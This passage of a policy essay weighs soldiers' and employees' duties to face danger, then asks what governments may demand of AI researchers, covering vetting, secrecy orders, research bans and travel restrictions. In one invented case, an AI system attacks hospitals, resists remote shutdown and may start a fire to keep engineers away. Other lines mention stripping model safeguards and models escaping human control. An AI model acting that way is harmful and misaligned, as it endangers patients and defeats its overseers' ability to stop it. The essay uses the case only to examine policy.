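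### What the two rules require

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the federal law governing the US armed forces, makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order, as the National Institute of Military Justice's *Sourcebook* (2025) explains. The maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior officer is five years in prison and a dishonourable discharge in peacetime, and death in wartime. A separate article punishes cowardice before the enemy. Executions are extremely rare. The United States last executed a soldier for desertion in January 1945, when a firing squad shot Eddie Slovik.

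An order is lawful only if it relates to military duty. A captain may order a private into a burning building to save ammunition, but not to save the captain's own belongings. If the purpose is military, no degree of danger alone makes the order unlawful. The British general Sir John Hackett described soldiers as serving under an "unlimited liability", borrowing the commercial term to mean that there is no limit on what they may have to give.

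The leading case on the civilian rule began at Whirlpool's household appliance factory in Marion, Ohio. Conveyors carried parts overhead, and a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught any that fell. Maintenance workers sometimes had to step on the screen to clear it. In June 1974, one of them fell through it and died. Twelve days later, a foreman told Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell to work on an old section of the same screen. They refused, so the company sent them home without pay for the last six hours of their shift and put written reprimands in their files.

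In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Labor Department regulation on which the two men relied. Under this regulation, an employer may not punish a worker for refusing a task if she meets all of these conditions:

- She refuses in good faith.
- A reasonable person in her position would conclude that there is a real danger of death or serious injury.
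- The danger is too urgent for the usual remedies, such as an inspection by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).
- Where possible, she has asked her employer to correct the danger, and the employer has not done so.
- She has no reasonable alternative to refusing, such as a safe assignment that she could do instead.

The court expected such cases to be rare and agreed with the Labor Department that workers have no general right to walk off the job because conditions are unsafe. An employer doesn't have to pay a worker for the work she refuses. If it punishes her unlawfully, she must rely on the Secretary of Labor to enforce her right, according to the National Law Review.

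The civilian rule depends on how much danger the worker is in, so she may leave even if staying would save a hundred people. A soldier may have to stay even if staying would achieve very little, because the military rule depends on the purpose of the order. Neither rule requires anyone to weigh the danger against the good that staying would do, although proportionality seems to require it.

Federal safety rules give civilian government workers much the same right as private employees to refuse an imminently dangerous task, but they exclude military personnel. So the right to refuse also doesn't depend on whether the employer is public or private. If a civilian mechanic and a soldier are repairing a truck in the same army workshop and the lift starts to fail, only the mechanic has a legal right to refuse to go under the truck.

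### Soldiers agreed to it

One answer is that soldiers agree to face danger when they enlist. A recruit who signs the US enlistment form accepts that she may have to serve in combat or other hazardous situations and obey all lawful orders. These terms are much clearer than the exit terms that OpenAI's staff discovered only when they were leaving. But the recruit also accepts that the laws governing her service may change without notice, whatever the form says. During the Iraq war, the Army kept tens of thousands of soldiers past the dates they expected to leave.

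Conscripts never agreed to serve. The United States drafted more than 1.8 million men during the Vietnam war, and military law punished them for disobedience just as it punished volunteers. Someone who thinks that only consent can justify the military rule could reply that these men should have been free to refuse. That is consistent, but it would make conscription nearly useless, since conscripts could leave whenever the fighting started.

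Consent also doesn't explain why an employee can't make the same promise. Suppose a company offered an engineer $2 million a year if she agreed to stay at her post in any emergency and go to prison if she left. An American court would not enforce the agreement. American law once enforced similar agreements against merchant sailors. In 1895, four men who had signed on to a ship called the Arago left it in Oregon. The authorities jailed them until the ship was ready to sail and then put them back on board, where they refused to work. In Robertson v. Baldwin (1897), the Supreme Court held that this did not violate the constitutional ban on involuntary servitude, because sailors' contracts had always been an exception. Congress abolished imprisonment for desertion by merchant sailors in 1915.

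There are good reasons not to enforce such promises. If half the applicants for a job will sign away their right to leave, the other half may not get hired. And an employer who can hold people to dangerous work has less reason to make it safer. But both reasons also apply to the military, which recruits many 18-year-olds with few other prospects. Consent matters, because it's fairer to send someone who chose the risk than someone who didn't, but it can't explain on its own why the law enforces a soldier's promise and not an employee's.

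### Armies couldn't work otherwise

Suppose ten soldiers are guarding a bridge. If they all stay, each has a 5% chance of dying. A soldier who slips away while the others stay has only a 1% chance. If they all run, the enemy catches up with them and each has a 20% chance. If nine run, the tenth will almost certainly die by staying. Each soldier is therefore safer leaving, whatever the others do, but they are all safer if everyone stays than if everyone runs. The soldiers have reason to want a punishment that keeps them at the bridge, because it lowers each soldier's risk from 20% to 5%. The punishment works like the fine that made both developers test their models.

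This argument doesn't cover every dangerous order. A general may sacrifice one unit so that the rest of the army can escape, and that unit gains nothing by obeying. Such an order could be necessary only for other people's sake, so it requires a much stronger justification.

Firefighters also depend on each other, and a nuclear plant's operators may be the only people who can prevent a meltdown. Yet we don't usually threaten them with prison for leaving. In March 2011, about 650 workers left the damaged Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan at one of the worst moments of the accident. About 70 stayed to keep the reactors under control, although they were civilians and could not have been court-martialed for leaving. Prime Minister Naoto Kan had gone to the headquarters of the plant's owner, TEPCO, to insist that the company not abandon the site, though TEPCO denied having planned to.

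Some places, such as Ontario, limit emergency workers' right to refuse unsafe work. Firefighters, police officers and certain other workers there lose that right when the danger is a normal part of their job, or when refusing would directly endanger somebody else. But a firefighter who leaves will typically be fired rather than imprisoned, and she can resign before the next fire. If fire brigades can function with this milder rule, an army needs to explain why it can't.

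The best explanation is that soldiers, unlike firefighters, face an enemy who often attacks in order to make them run. If soldiers could lawfully leave whenever death seemed imminent, the enemy could exploit that right by making them fear for their lives. Pay and comradeship may keep most soldiers in place, but a line can collapse when only a few leave.

This supports some penalty for leaving, but not necessarily a severe one. A modern army can evidently manage with a much lighter threat than execution. Germany has no death penalty, and the ordinary maximum for refusing to obey is three years in prison. German law is still stricter than a History.com article by Blakemore makes it sound. The article reports that many German soldiers refuse combat assignments or disobey orders without consequences, but under the German military criminal code, fear of personal danger is no excuse when a soldier's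 duty requires him to face it.

### Soldiers act for the state

A soldier who kills enemy soldiers within the laws of war commits no crime, even if her country started the war unjustly. Thorburn (2019), in *Soldiers as Public Officials*, argues that this is because soldiers are public officials, so their acts in war count as acts of the state. He is defending their immunity from prosecution, not claiming that they must accept danger, but his idea suggests a reason why they might have to. An officer's order to hold a position expresses a public decision, whereas a factory foreman's order expresses only the company's decision.

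In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, Estlund explains how a public decision can bind someone who disagrees with it. In one example, a jailer knows that a court has imposed a 20-year sentence for a crime that deserves five at most. Estlund thinks the jailer should still carry out the sentence, because a fair and careful trial produced it. Similarly, a soldier who thinks a war is unjust may have a duty to fight in it, provided her state has taken proper care to find out whether it is just. In *The Weight of Authority in War* (2025), Estlund discusses cases in which the state has made an honest mistake and has considered all the significant evidence available to the soldier.

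We could extend this argument from injustice to danger. A soldier who thinks taking a hill isn't worth her life sees only part of the battle, so if her commanders have weighed the danger carefully, perhaps she shouldn't overrule them. Whirlpool had no comparable process for weighing danger. Its foreman ordered two men onto a screen where a colleague had recently died, apparently against the company's own instructions.

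However, the argument concerns who should decide and does not settle how much they may demand. Tax inspectors are public officials too, and nobody thinks they must stay at their desks if it would kill them. The army's civilian mechanic works for the same government as the soldier and may refuse to go under the truck. Estlund also grants that the jailer must be free to resign with due notice, even if he may not resign on the spot to avoid carrying out the sentence. A soldier may have to wait years for her term to end. The public authority view can justify forbidding people to leave in the middle of an emergency, but it needs a further argument to justify such a long notice period.

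### Defence is a burden that citizens share

In *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism*, Fabre begins with duties that citizens owe to each other. If we must sometimes protect other people from grave violence, we must also prepare to do so. A man who can't swim has no duty to rescue a drowning child, but he was wrong not to learn if he could easily have done so and had good reason to expect such an emergency. Fabre thinks citizens may likewise have a duty to maintain an army before anyone attacks. The duties to rescue and to prepare both lapse when the burden becomes excessive.

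This limit may still allow a state to order people to risk death, if the risk is judged before anyone knows who will have to fight. Suppose a country of 10 million adults expects an invasion that will kill 1 in 1,000 of them. It could stop the invasion with an army of 100,000 people chosen by lot, of whom 1 in 100 would die. Before the draw, this plan lowers each adult's risk of death from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

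| | No army | Army chosen by lot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Each adult's risk before the draw | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk to those chosen | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Risk to everyone else | 1 in 1,000 | None |

Everybody has a good reason to accept the lottery before the draw. Afterwards, the people chosen face ten times the danger they would have faced without an army, and each of them would be safer backing out. If they all backed out, the country would have no army and 9,000 more people would die. Tadros found this kind of conscription harder to defend than throwing Bertha to the tiger, because most of those chosen would have survived without it. Even so, someone who would happily have let others fight for her has a weak complaint if she is chosen.

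The fairness argument explains the difference from Whirlpool well. Deemer and Cornwell were maintaining a conveyor for a company that could have bought a stronger screen, not taking their turn at a burden that everyone shared. But the argument doesn't apply only to soldiers. German municipalities that can't find enough volunteer firefighters may draft residents into a compulsory brigade. Explaining why soldiers face the harsher rule therefore requires both the fairness argument and the argument about enemies.

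The American military also doesn't spread the burden the way the lottery does. Less than 1% of Americans serve on active duty, and most of the others will never have to. Volunteers have taken on a danger that might otherwise fall on everybody, so in fairness the public has strong duties to them, such as caring for the wounded and not wasting their lives.

Fabre gives another reason to rely on volunteers. Military training can damage people morally by wearing down their normal reluctance to kill, and she thinks no one can reasonably expect an unwilling recruit to undergo this. A state may still train volunteers if it rigorously checks that they are able to consent and helps them recover afterwards. On this view, citizens share a duty to provide for defence, and consent helps determine who fights.

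### Dobos's conclusion

The arguments from necessity and fairness assume that a country needs an army, which Dobos later questioned. He used parts of his 2015 paper in the first chapter of *Ethics, Security, and the War-Machine* (2020). That chapter, on the moral damage that military conditioning does to soldiers, has a section on "obedience unto death", so he evidently counts this obedience among the harms of having a military. In UNSW Canberra's article about the book, *Ethics, Security and the War Machine* (2020), he says that whether to have a military at all matters at least as much as when to use it.

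According to Parkin's *The Morality of Militarization* (2020), Dobos doesn't claim that militaries are unjustified, but wants their defenders to carry the burden of argument. In a passage that Swanson (2022) quotes, Dobos writes that the costs and risks of a military may sometimes be too great to justify its existence, even if some wars are necessary. As an alternative, he suggests training the population to resist an invader through strikes and other nonviolent non-cooperation.

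Parkin would go further and abolish militaries. Fabre puts the burden of argument on abolitionists, because people who refuse to prepare for a rescue owe an explanation to those who may need rescuing. Malcolm, a full-time member of the Australian military, reviews Dobos's book in *Ethics, Security, & the War-Machine*. He accepts that Dobos has shown the question is open, but thinks Australia may face a threat serious enough to justify the costs.

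Strikes seem unlikely to stop an army that is willing to kill the strikers, at least soon enough to save most of them. But a country with friendly neighbours might need a much smaller army than it has, or none. Costa Rica has managed without one since 1948. A state that doesn't need an army can't appeal to military necessity when it punishes a soldier for saving her own life.

### Abuses of the military rule

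Even a state that needs an army may not need all the powers it claims over its soldiers. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for negligence, with an exception for combat in wartime. In Feres v. United States (1950), the Supreme Court went much further and barred claims by service members for injuries "incident to service". One of the claims it rejected came from the widow of Rudolph Feres, who died in a barracks fire in New York state. She alleged that the Army had housed him there although it knew, or should have known, that the heating system was dangerous. In another, an Army surgeon had left a towel two and a half feet long in a soldier's abdomen.

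Defenders of Feres say that lawsuits would undermine discipline and that injured soldiers receive benefits without having to prove fault. The second argument has some force, since most injured American employees also receive compensation from their employer's insurance and can't sue for negligence. But those employees can refuse the most urgent dangers, and the government can fine their employer for ignoring safety rules. Soldiers can't refuse. As for discipline, compensating a man for the towel left in his stomach would hardly have stopped anyone from obeying orders in battle. In a 1987 dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Feres was wrongly decided. Since 2019, Congress has allowed service members to claim compensation for malpractice in military hospitals, but the Defense Department decides the claims itself.

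Stanley Jaffee's case shows how far the protection of officials can go. Jaffee said that in 1953 the Army ordered him and other soldiers to stand unprotected in an open field in Nevada while it exploded a nuclear bomb nearby. He later developed inoperable cancer. He alleged that officials knew about the danger and deliberately exposed the soldiers without telling them. In Jaffee v. United States, a federal appeals court decided in 1979 that he could seek an order requiring the government to warn the other soldiers, but not one requiring it to provide medical care. In 1981, the same court rejected his claim for damages against the officials, largely because of Feres. The court assumed for the sake of argument that his allegations were true, and no trial tested them.

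The tests may have had a real military purpose, since the Army wanted to know how troops would behave on a nuclear battlefield. But the troops in Nevada were not under attack, and the Army had plenty of time to explain the risks and ask for volunteers. If Jaffee's account is right, the order therefore failed the necessity test. Deceiving soldiers also undermines the argument from public authority, because people can't contest a decision when officials have hidden its dangers from them.

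The military may also give soldiers drugs that regulators haven't approved. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Food and Drug Administration let the military give troops pyridostigmine bromide, a pill meant to protect them against nerve gas, without their consent. About 250,000 Americans took it. This was easier to defend than the Nevada test because Iraq had used chemical weapons before, the pill was supposed to protect the person who took it, and a soldier who collapsed would have endangered others. But the pill's benefits in battle were unproven, and many soldiers received little information about it.

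In 1998, Congress restricted the power to waive troops' consent to an unapproved drug, so that only the president can do it. The waiver must be for a particular military operation, and the president must state in writing that obtaining consent is not in the interests of national security. In 2003 and 2004, a federal judge stopped the Pentagon from forcing soldiers to take an anthrax vaccine, because regulators had not properly approved it for that use and the president had not signed a waiver. Soldiers still had a duty to accept danger, but someone had to take public responsibility for adding to it.

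### An engineer at a burning data centre

In an invented case, an AI system running in a data centre is attacking the region's hospitals, and remote commands no longer stop it. Ruth, an engineer, is the only person on site who knows how to cut the backup power by hand, which would take an hour. A fire is spreading from the battery room. People who know the building think she has a 1 in 20 chance of dying if she stays, and expect about 100 patients to die if she leaves. Her superior orders her to stay, but she wants to leave.

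If Ruth is a soldier and the military runs the site, the order is almost certainly lawful. She could go to prison for disobeying it, and her fear of the fire would be a poor defence. If she works for a company, she probably meets every condition of the refusal rule, because the danger is real, there is no time for an inspection, and her employer can't put the fire out. The company can withhold her pay for the hour but can't dismiss her for refusing. The 100 patients make no difference to either result.

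The people at risk matter a great deal morally, but they are in the same danger whoever employs Ruth. Several of the usual grounds for compulsion therefore apply equally to a soldier and an employee. A duty of easy rescue wouldn't require either to take a 1 in 20 chance of death. If Ruth had ignored warnings and disabled the remote shutdown herself, she would have a strong liability to bear the risk in either role. And if 100 expected deaths were enough to justify forcing her to stay as the lesser evil, that would also be true in both cases.

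The argument about enemies doesn't neatly distinguish soldiers from employees either. If the fire is an accident, Ruth the soldier is in the position of a firefighter. If the attackers started it to keep engineers away, or the AI system did so by overheating the batteries, a right to leave would help them win. But it would help them just as much if Ruth were a civilian.

Armies and employers have different purposes and may ask different things of people in advance. An army needs soldiers who will reliably face an enemy, so it can't let them stop each time to work out whether there is really an emergency. If the public has fairly assigned some people to this work, with their consent where possible, it may hold them to their posts when their turn comes. Military necessity and the fair sharing of this work therefore best justify treating Ruth the soldier differently from an employee. Public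 authority determines who may give the order, and consent makes it fairer to give it to her.

This justification has limits that military law doesn't recognise. Her commander should have looked for a safer method, and the danger should be proportionate to what she can achieve. The government should compensate her, or her family, if she is hurt. It should also be liable if its neglect of the batteries caused the fire, but Feres would prevent this. The battlefield reasons apply only indirectly here, so they might justify discharging her for leaving, but hardly imprisoning her for five years.

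A company has no similar claim on Ruth as an employee. She didn't agree to take a turn at a public burden when she took an engineering job, and her manager may care more about the hardware than about the hospitals. Her right to leave also gives the company a reason to install a second shutdown switch before anyone needs it.

Even so, it would be reckless to run such a system and hope that somebody will stay. The company could recruit an emergency crew who understand the danger, train for it and receive extra pay. Members could resign with notice, but not during an emergency. Under the current American rule, the company might be unable to discipline a member who left during one. A legislature could give it that power through an exception like Ontario's for firefighters, as long as the crew existed to protect the public and the heaviest penalty was dismissal.

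## What may governments require of people who build AI?

An engineer who dislikes her employer's rules can look for another employer. If a government makes the rules, changing jobs may not help, and some governments can stop her from leaving the country. So a government can't justify its demands by pointing to her freedom to leave. The mildest demand is that she let officials check whether they can trust her.

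### Vetting people with dangerous jobs

American nuclear workers already accept very intrusive checks. The Human Reliability Program covers people who work on nuclear explosives or have access to the most dangerous quantities of nuclear material. The Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?* lists the main requirements:

- They must hold a Q clearance, which allows access to top-secret nuclear information, and update their security questionnaire every year.
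- A doctor assesses them every year. The assessment includes a psychological interview and, every third year, a psychological test.
- They take unannounced drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and must not have used LSD in the previous five years.
- After five days of sick leave, they must see the programme's doctor or psychologist before returning to work.
- They must report anything about themselves or their certified colleagues that might make them unreliable, such as moodiness, unusual stress or recurring money problems.

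Few people would accept this for an ordinary office job. It is easier to defend for nuclear workers because one dishonest or unstable person could kill thousands, and everyone who applies can find out what the job involves.

Before extending the programme to a new kind of position, officials must consider whether locks or other controls would make the vetting unnecessary, which is in effect a necessity test. A supervisor who suspends a worker must give written reasons within 24 hours, and the suspension alone is not grounds for cutting pay. A worker who loses her certification can demand a hearing, call witnesses and bring a lawyer at her own expense. In 2018, the Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* rule clarified the burden of proof at these hearings.

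The US government considered similar vetting for biologists after the anthrax attacks of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI's investigation focused on American scientists. Prosecutors were preparing to charge a scientist at a federal laboratory when he killed himself in 2008. Even so, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised the next year against a national reliability programme for researchers who handle the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins.

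NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) argued that the government had already tightened its rules enough. Researchers had to give their fingerprints and pass a check against criminal and terrorism databases, and fewer than 1% failed. The board took the low failure rate as a sign that institutions were turning away unsuitable people beforehand. But the check may instead have been poor at detecting them. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) noted that people accused or convicted in several major espionage and terrorism cases had passed screening.

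The board also found little evidence that more tests would help. Psychological tests often detect major mental illness, but the board thought that identifying someone with malicious intentions was extremely difficult, if not impossible. It called credit checks "essentially meaningless" because graduate students and tenured professors have such different finances. It feared that heavy vetting would drive talented young researchers into other fields and dangerous research into countries with looser rules. Vetting might even make an attack by one of the remaining researchers more likely, by isolating them from other scientists.

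In 2012, the government compromised by putting the most dangerous pathogens in a top tier. It required laboratories that hold them to assess people's suitability before granting access, and to keep assessing them afterwards.

A similar compromise would suit AI companies. Model weights resemble pathogens in that a thief needs only one small sample or copy, and the owner may not notice the theft. But model weights don't occur in nature, and only a few companies have the most capable ones, so guarding them achieves more than guarding a pathogen that can also be found in the wild. Close vetting is therefore reasonable for the few people who can copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards, and hard to justify for everybody else. It should also leave out tests that don't predict anything. The rule about LSD, for example, might well exclude more good researchers than thieves from San Francisco's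 AI companies.

### What the June 2026 memorandum says about vetting

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies to protect their technology. These partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, shared intelligence and joint security tests. The memorandum doesn't order any company to vet anybody, and the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the effort as voluntary.

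However, staff may object to vetting even if their company joins the scheme willingly. If the company makes vetting a condition of employment, an engineer who refuses could lose her job. She would also have less protection than a nuclear worker, because the memorandum expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials wrongly advised her employer not to trust her, she would need another legal basis to challenge them. A company could fix part of this problem by promising its staff written reasons and a hearing before it asks the government for help.

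### Screening by nationality or by conduct

Most of the Human Reliability Program concerns how people behave, but its clearance requirement keeps out nearly all foreigners, since generally only US citizens can hold a security clearance. An AI company that copied the whole programme would lose many of its best researchers.

Suppose 10,000 people work at frontier developers and half of them are foreign. Ten are spies, eight of them foreign, so a foreign employee is four times as likely as an American to be a spy. Excluding all the foreigners would remove eight spies and 4,992 innocent people and leave two spies in place. If only 300 people need access to the model weights, the companies could instead vet all 300 closely, including the Americans.

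Officials have some reason to consider an employee's nationality. A hostile government can threaten an employee's parents if they still live under its rule, and American officials may find it hard to check the employee's record in that country. But how much pressure a government can apply depends on where the relatives live, not on the employee's citizenship. An American with parents in Shanghai may be easier to pressure than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has emigrated. Nationality is therefore a reason to ask an employee more questions, but it isn't enough to establish whether a foreign government could pressure them.

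NSABB took roughly this position. It wanted checks on foreign researchers to be as rigorous as checks on those born in America, and quick enough not to hinder recruitment. The law was stricter, because it barred citizens of countries the US government regards as sponsors of terrorism unless they were permanent residents. The export order of June 2026 was cruder still, since it excluded foreigners without any individual checks. Being born in a particular country doesn't make anyone morally liable to lose their work, so a rule like this has to rely on the lesser-evil justification, which is weak when officials could have checked people individually.

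### Inventors who must keep quiet

A government can also order someone to keep her own invention secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who wilfully breaks the order faces up to two years in prison. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

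Under the act, inventors who would otherwise have received a patent can claim compensation for the damage the order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the two sides can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. This follows the same principle as the Armstrong decision about the unfinished navy boats. However, the inventor has to prove how much she would have earned from an invention that was kept secret, which is difficult.

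Officials can easily classify too much, because they get blamed if a disclosure helps an enemy but rarely if a useful idea goes to waste. In 1978, the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months. Modern online banking depends on encryption research that was just beginning at the time.

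The act does little about AI, because its secrecy orders mainly affect people who apply for patents. The researcher who found a cheap way to strip out a model's safeguards could post her method online. A law that closed this gap would restrict ordinary speech, which is a harder problem. In 1979, the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case six months later after another publication printed much the same information.

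The researcher still has a strong duty not to publish her method if criminals could use it within hours and developers can't yet block it. An order that enforced this duty for 90 days, while developers prepared a defence, would be easy to justify. An indefinite order would need much better evidence, especially once other people had found the same method. Either order should let her tell the affected companies and a regulator, since they can't prepare a defence against a method they don't know about.

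### Treaties that would forbid research

The researcher can keep working under a secrecy order, but some proposed treaties would stop her. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, published a draft international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI until it is safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used to train models. Coalition members would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify.

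The reason for banning research as well as large training runs is that research produces methods that need less computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years after a treaty took effect, the requirement would halve six times. A developer using the most computing power the treaty allowed could then build a model that would have needed 64 times as much when the treaty began, so the limit would no longer prevent much.

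Anyone who values free inquiry should be uneasy about such a ban. John Stuart Mill argued that people who suppress an opinion assume they can't be wrong, and officials who suppress research also have to guess what it would have found. A more efficient training method might help somebody build a superintelligence, but it might also help a hospital build a small model for reading X-rays. Some research that makes models more capable also makes them easier to test. To enforce the ban, officials might also have to read researchers' messages and monitor their conversations.

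The standard reply is that free inquiry has never included a right to use whatever method one likes. Doctors may study how a disease spreads, but they may not infect people without their consent to find out. This reply is good when the treaty forbids a researcher to train an enormous model, because that is a dangerous experiment, and she remains free to think and write about what it might have shown. It is much less convincing when the treaty forbids her to work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, because then the treaty is meant to suppress the idea itself.

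Sometimes an idea is dangerous enough to suppress. Hardly anyone thinks that scientists have a right to publish a simple recipe for a nerve agent. Supporters of a research ban need to show that the forbidden algorithms are similarly dangerous, which depends on whether more capable models would escape human control. If they would, the argument about the 64-fold improvement is strong, and the ban could be justified as a lesser evil. If not, the ban would deprive people of useful knowledge for no good reason.

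A ban is easier to defend if it names specific techniques, lets independent scientists grant exceptions, and expires unless governments renew it. Fairness supports a ban only if every country with a serious AI industry takes part. The United States already offers inventors compensation for keeping their inventions secret, so it would be odd to offer nothing to people whose whole field a ban had made illegal.

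### Permission to travel

Several news organisations have reported that China restricts foreign travel by people who work in AI. Some of the evidence is official and some comes from unnamed sources.

In 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not forbidden it. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, the authorities were worried about data leaks, stolen technology and foreign companies poaching staff.

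The next reports concerned Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore and Meta had agreed to buy for $2 billion. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays a March *Financial Times* report based on three unnamed sources. According to that report, officials summoned two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing, questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules, and told them they couldn't leave the country. Fortune (2026) notes that China routinely imposes such bans on people it may investigate.

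The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* describes a broader restriction that Bloomberg reported in May 2026. Some founders, executives and researchers at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. Neither the companies nor the industry ministry responded to requests for comment. In late September, Bloomberg added that some of these people's spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Hindustan Times' *Spouses, children of key Chinese AI talent will need permission to travel* says the rule was meant to stop sensitive technical knowledge from reaching the United States and is not a complete ban.

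The Chinese government has published a regulation on exit and entry, which took effect on 15 September. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) explains that it widens the grounds for stopping citizens from leaving to include certain export-control and technology violations. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) reports that the violation must be one that might endanger China's industrial or technological security. The government's declared aims include protecting national sovereignty, security and development interests, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026).

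The regulation doesn't confirm the approval system that Bloomberg reported. An engineer at DeepSeek who has broken no rules shouldn't fall under the published exit ban, but under the reported system she may need permission for a holiday in Thailand. That system is probably real, because Bloomberg's reports are detailed and fit what two other newspapers had found earlier. But nobody outside the government knows how many people it covers, and most other articles about it repeat Bloomberg. It may also be hard to predict how the published rule will be applied. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the activities it covers "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

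The reported reasons are about keeping China's technology and staff out of American hands, not about collective AI safety. Another government might still copy the policy to stop travelling researchers from revealing how to build a dangerous model, but they could reveal it just as well by email. A travel limit is much better at stopping them from taking jobs abroad, and a duty to keep secrets doesn't require them to spend their careers in one country.

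Travel limits also make every other demand harder to escape. A researcher who can emigrate may put up with vetting and secrecy because she could leave if they became unbearable. Once officials control her passport, they have less reason to keep their other demands moderate. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but not ratified, recognises everyone's right to leave any country. It allows exceptions for national security if they are set out in law and necessary.

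American workers with security clearances also face travel rules. They have to report private trips abroad and may need approval in advance. But they accept these rules when they apply for the clearance, and they can give the clearance up. The Chinese system, as Bloomberg describes it, can cover people who never applied for anything like a clearance.

Restrictions on the families are the hardest to justify. A researcher's ten-year-old son knows no secrets and has promised nothing. Keeping him in China protects technology mainly by giving his mother a reason to come back, which uses a child as security for his parent's behaviour. A short travel ban on a researcher who is demonstrably about to sell a dangerous model might be a lesser evil, but it's very hard to imagine a case in which her son would have to stay behind too.

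### Palantir's case for national service

Governments have demanded more of soldiers than of any engineer. Palantir, an American company that sells software to armies and police forces, thinks governments may ask too little of engineers. On 18 April 2026, it posted a 22-point summary of a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. The post had 32 million views within days (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

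Palantir's *The Technological Republic in brief* says that Silicon Valley owes a "moral debt" to the country that made its rise possible, and that its engineers have "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". It also calls national service a universal duty and urges Americans to consider giving up the all-volunteer military, so that they fight the next war only if "everyone shares in the risk and the cost".

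The post doesn't spell out an argument, but we can reconstruct one from the principle of fairness:

1. People who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe a fair share of its burdens.
2. Silicon Valley's engineers have benefited enormously from their country's protection and institutions.
3. Defending the country is one of the burdens that make these benefits possible.
4. Military power increasingly depends on software, which engineers are unusually good at making.
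5. Engineers therefore owe their share by working on defence.

This establishes a duty at most. To justify drafting engineers, Palantir would also have to show that the duty is enforceable, and the post doesn't say that it is.

Brown (2026), in *This Big Tech Firm Wants To Reinstate the Draft*, rejects the idea of a debt altogether. Writing for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, she finds it weird to suggest that technology companies owe Americans anything beyond the goods and services people pay for. Her objection doesn't defeat the argument, because people don't buy protection from invasion as they buy a company's products, and George Klosko's version of fairness was designed for exactly such a benefit. But it does show a gap in the argument. Engineers already pay taxes, as do most people who benefit from the country's defence, and Palantir needs to explain why that isn't enough.

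The point about taxes is awkward for Palantir, which paid no federal income tax on $1.5 billion of American income in 2025 because of a lawful deduction for research spending, according to *Palantir wants to bring back the draft* (Gioino, 2026). More than half of its revenue comes from governments, and it has a $10 billion contract with the US Army. This conflict of interest doesn't make the company's argument unsound. But a duty to help defend the country doesn't oblige engineers to help a contractor make money, and if the government drafted them to work on Palantir's products, they would bear a burden partly for the benefit of its shareholders.

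The post suggests one answer to the objection about taxes, that paying them doesn't spread the risk of being killed. In a volunteer military, a small number of people face that risk while everyone else pays. This is a serious complaint, but it doesn't support drafting engineers to write software. The Libertarian Institute's *A Palantir Manifesto* criticises Karp for writing as if designing weapons were akin to military service, and it is right about the risk, since an engineer at a desk in Palo Alto shares hardly any of a soldier's danger. If fairness requires everyone to share the risk, engineers should enter the same draft lottery as people in other jobs.

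Universal service would also involve far more people than the military needs. About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year, and the armed forces take fewer than 200,000 new active-duty recruits, equal to about 1 in 20 of them. The government would have to choose soldiers by lottery or find civilian work for nearly everyone else. According to Gioino, the government must automatically register men aged 18 to 26 for a possible draft starting on 18 December 2026. Drafting any of them would still take an act of Congress.

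### Choosing people for their skills

A better argument for drafting engineers is necessity. The United States drafted doctors under special rules from 1950 to 1973 because too few volunteered and wounded soldiers would have died without them. The doctors hadn't benefited from their country more than other people had, but they could do essential work that others couldn't. A similar shortage of engineers could justify drafting them in a major war.

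So far, the US government has tried to attract engineers instead. In June 2025, the Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. The Army expected each to serve about 120 hours a year. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers for AI specialists and to begin setting up a reserve of experts from outside government.

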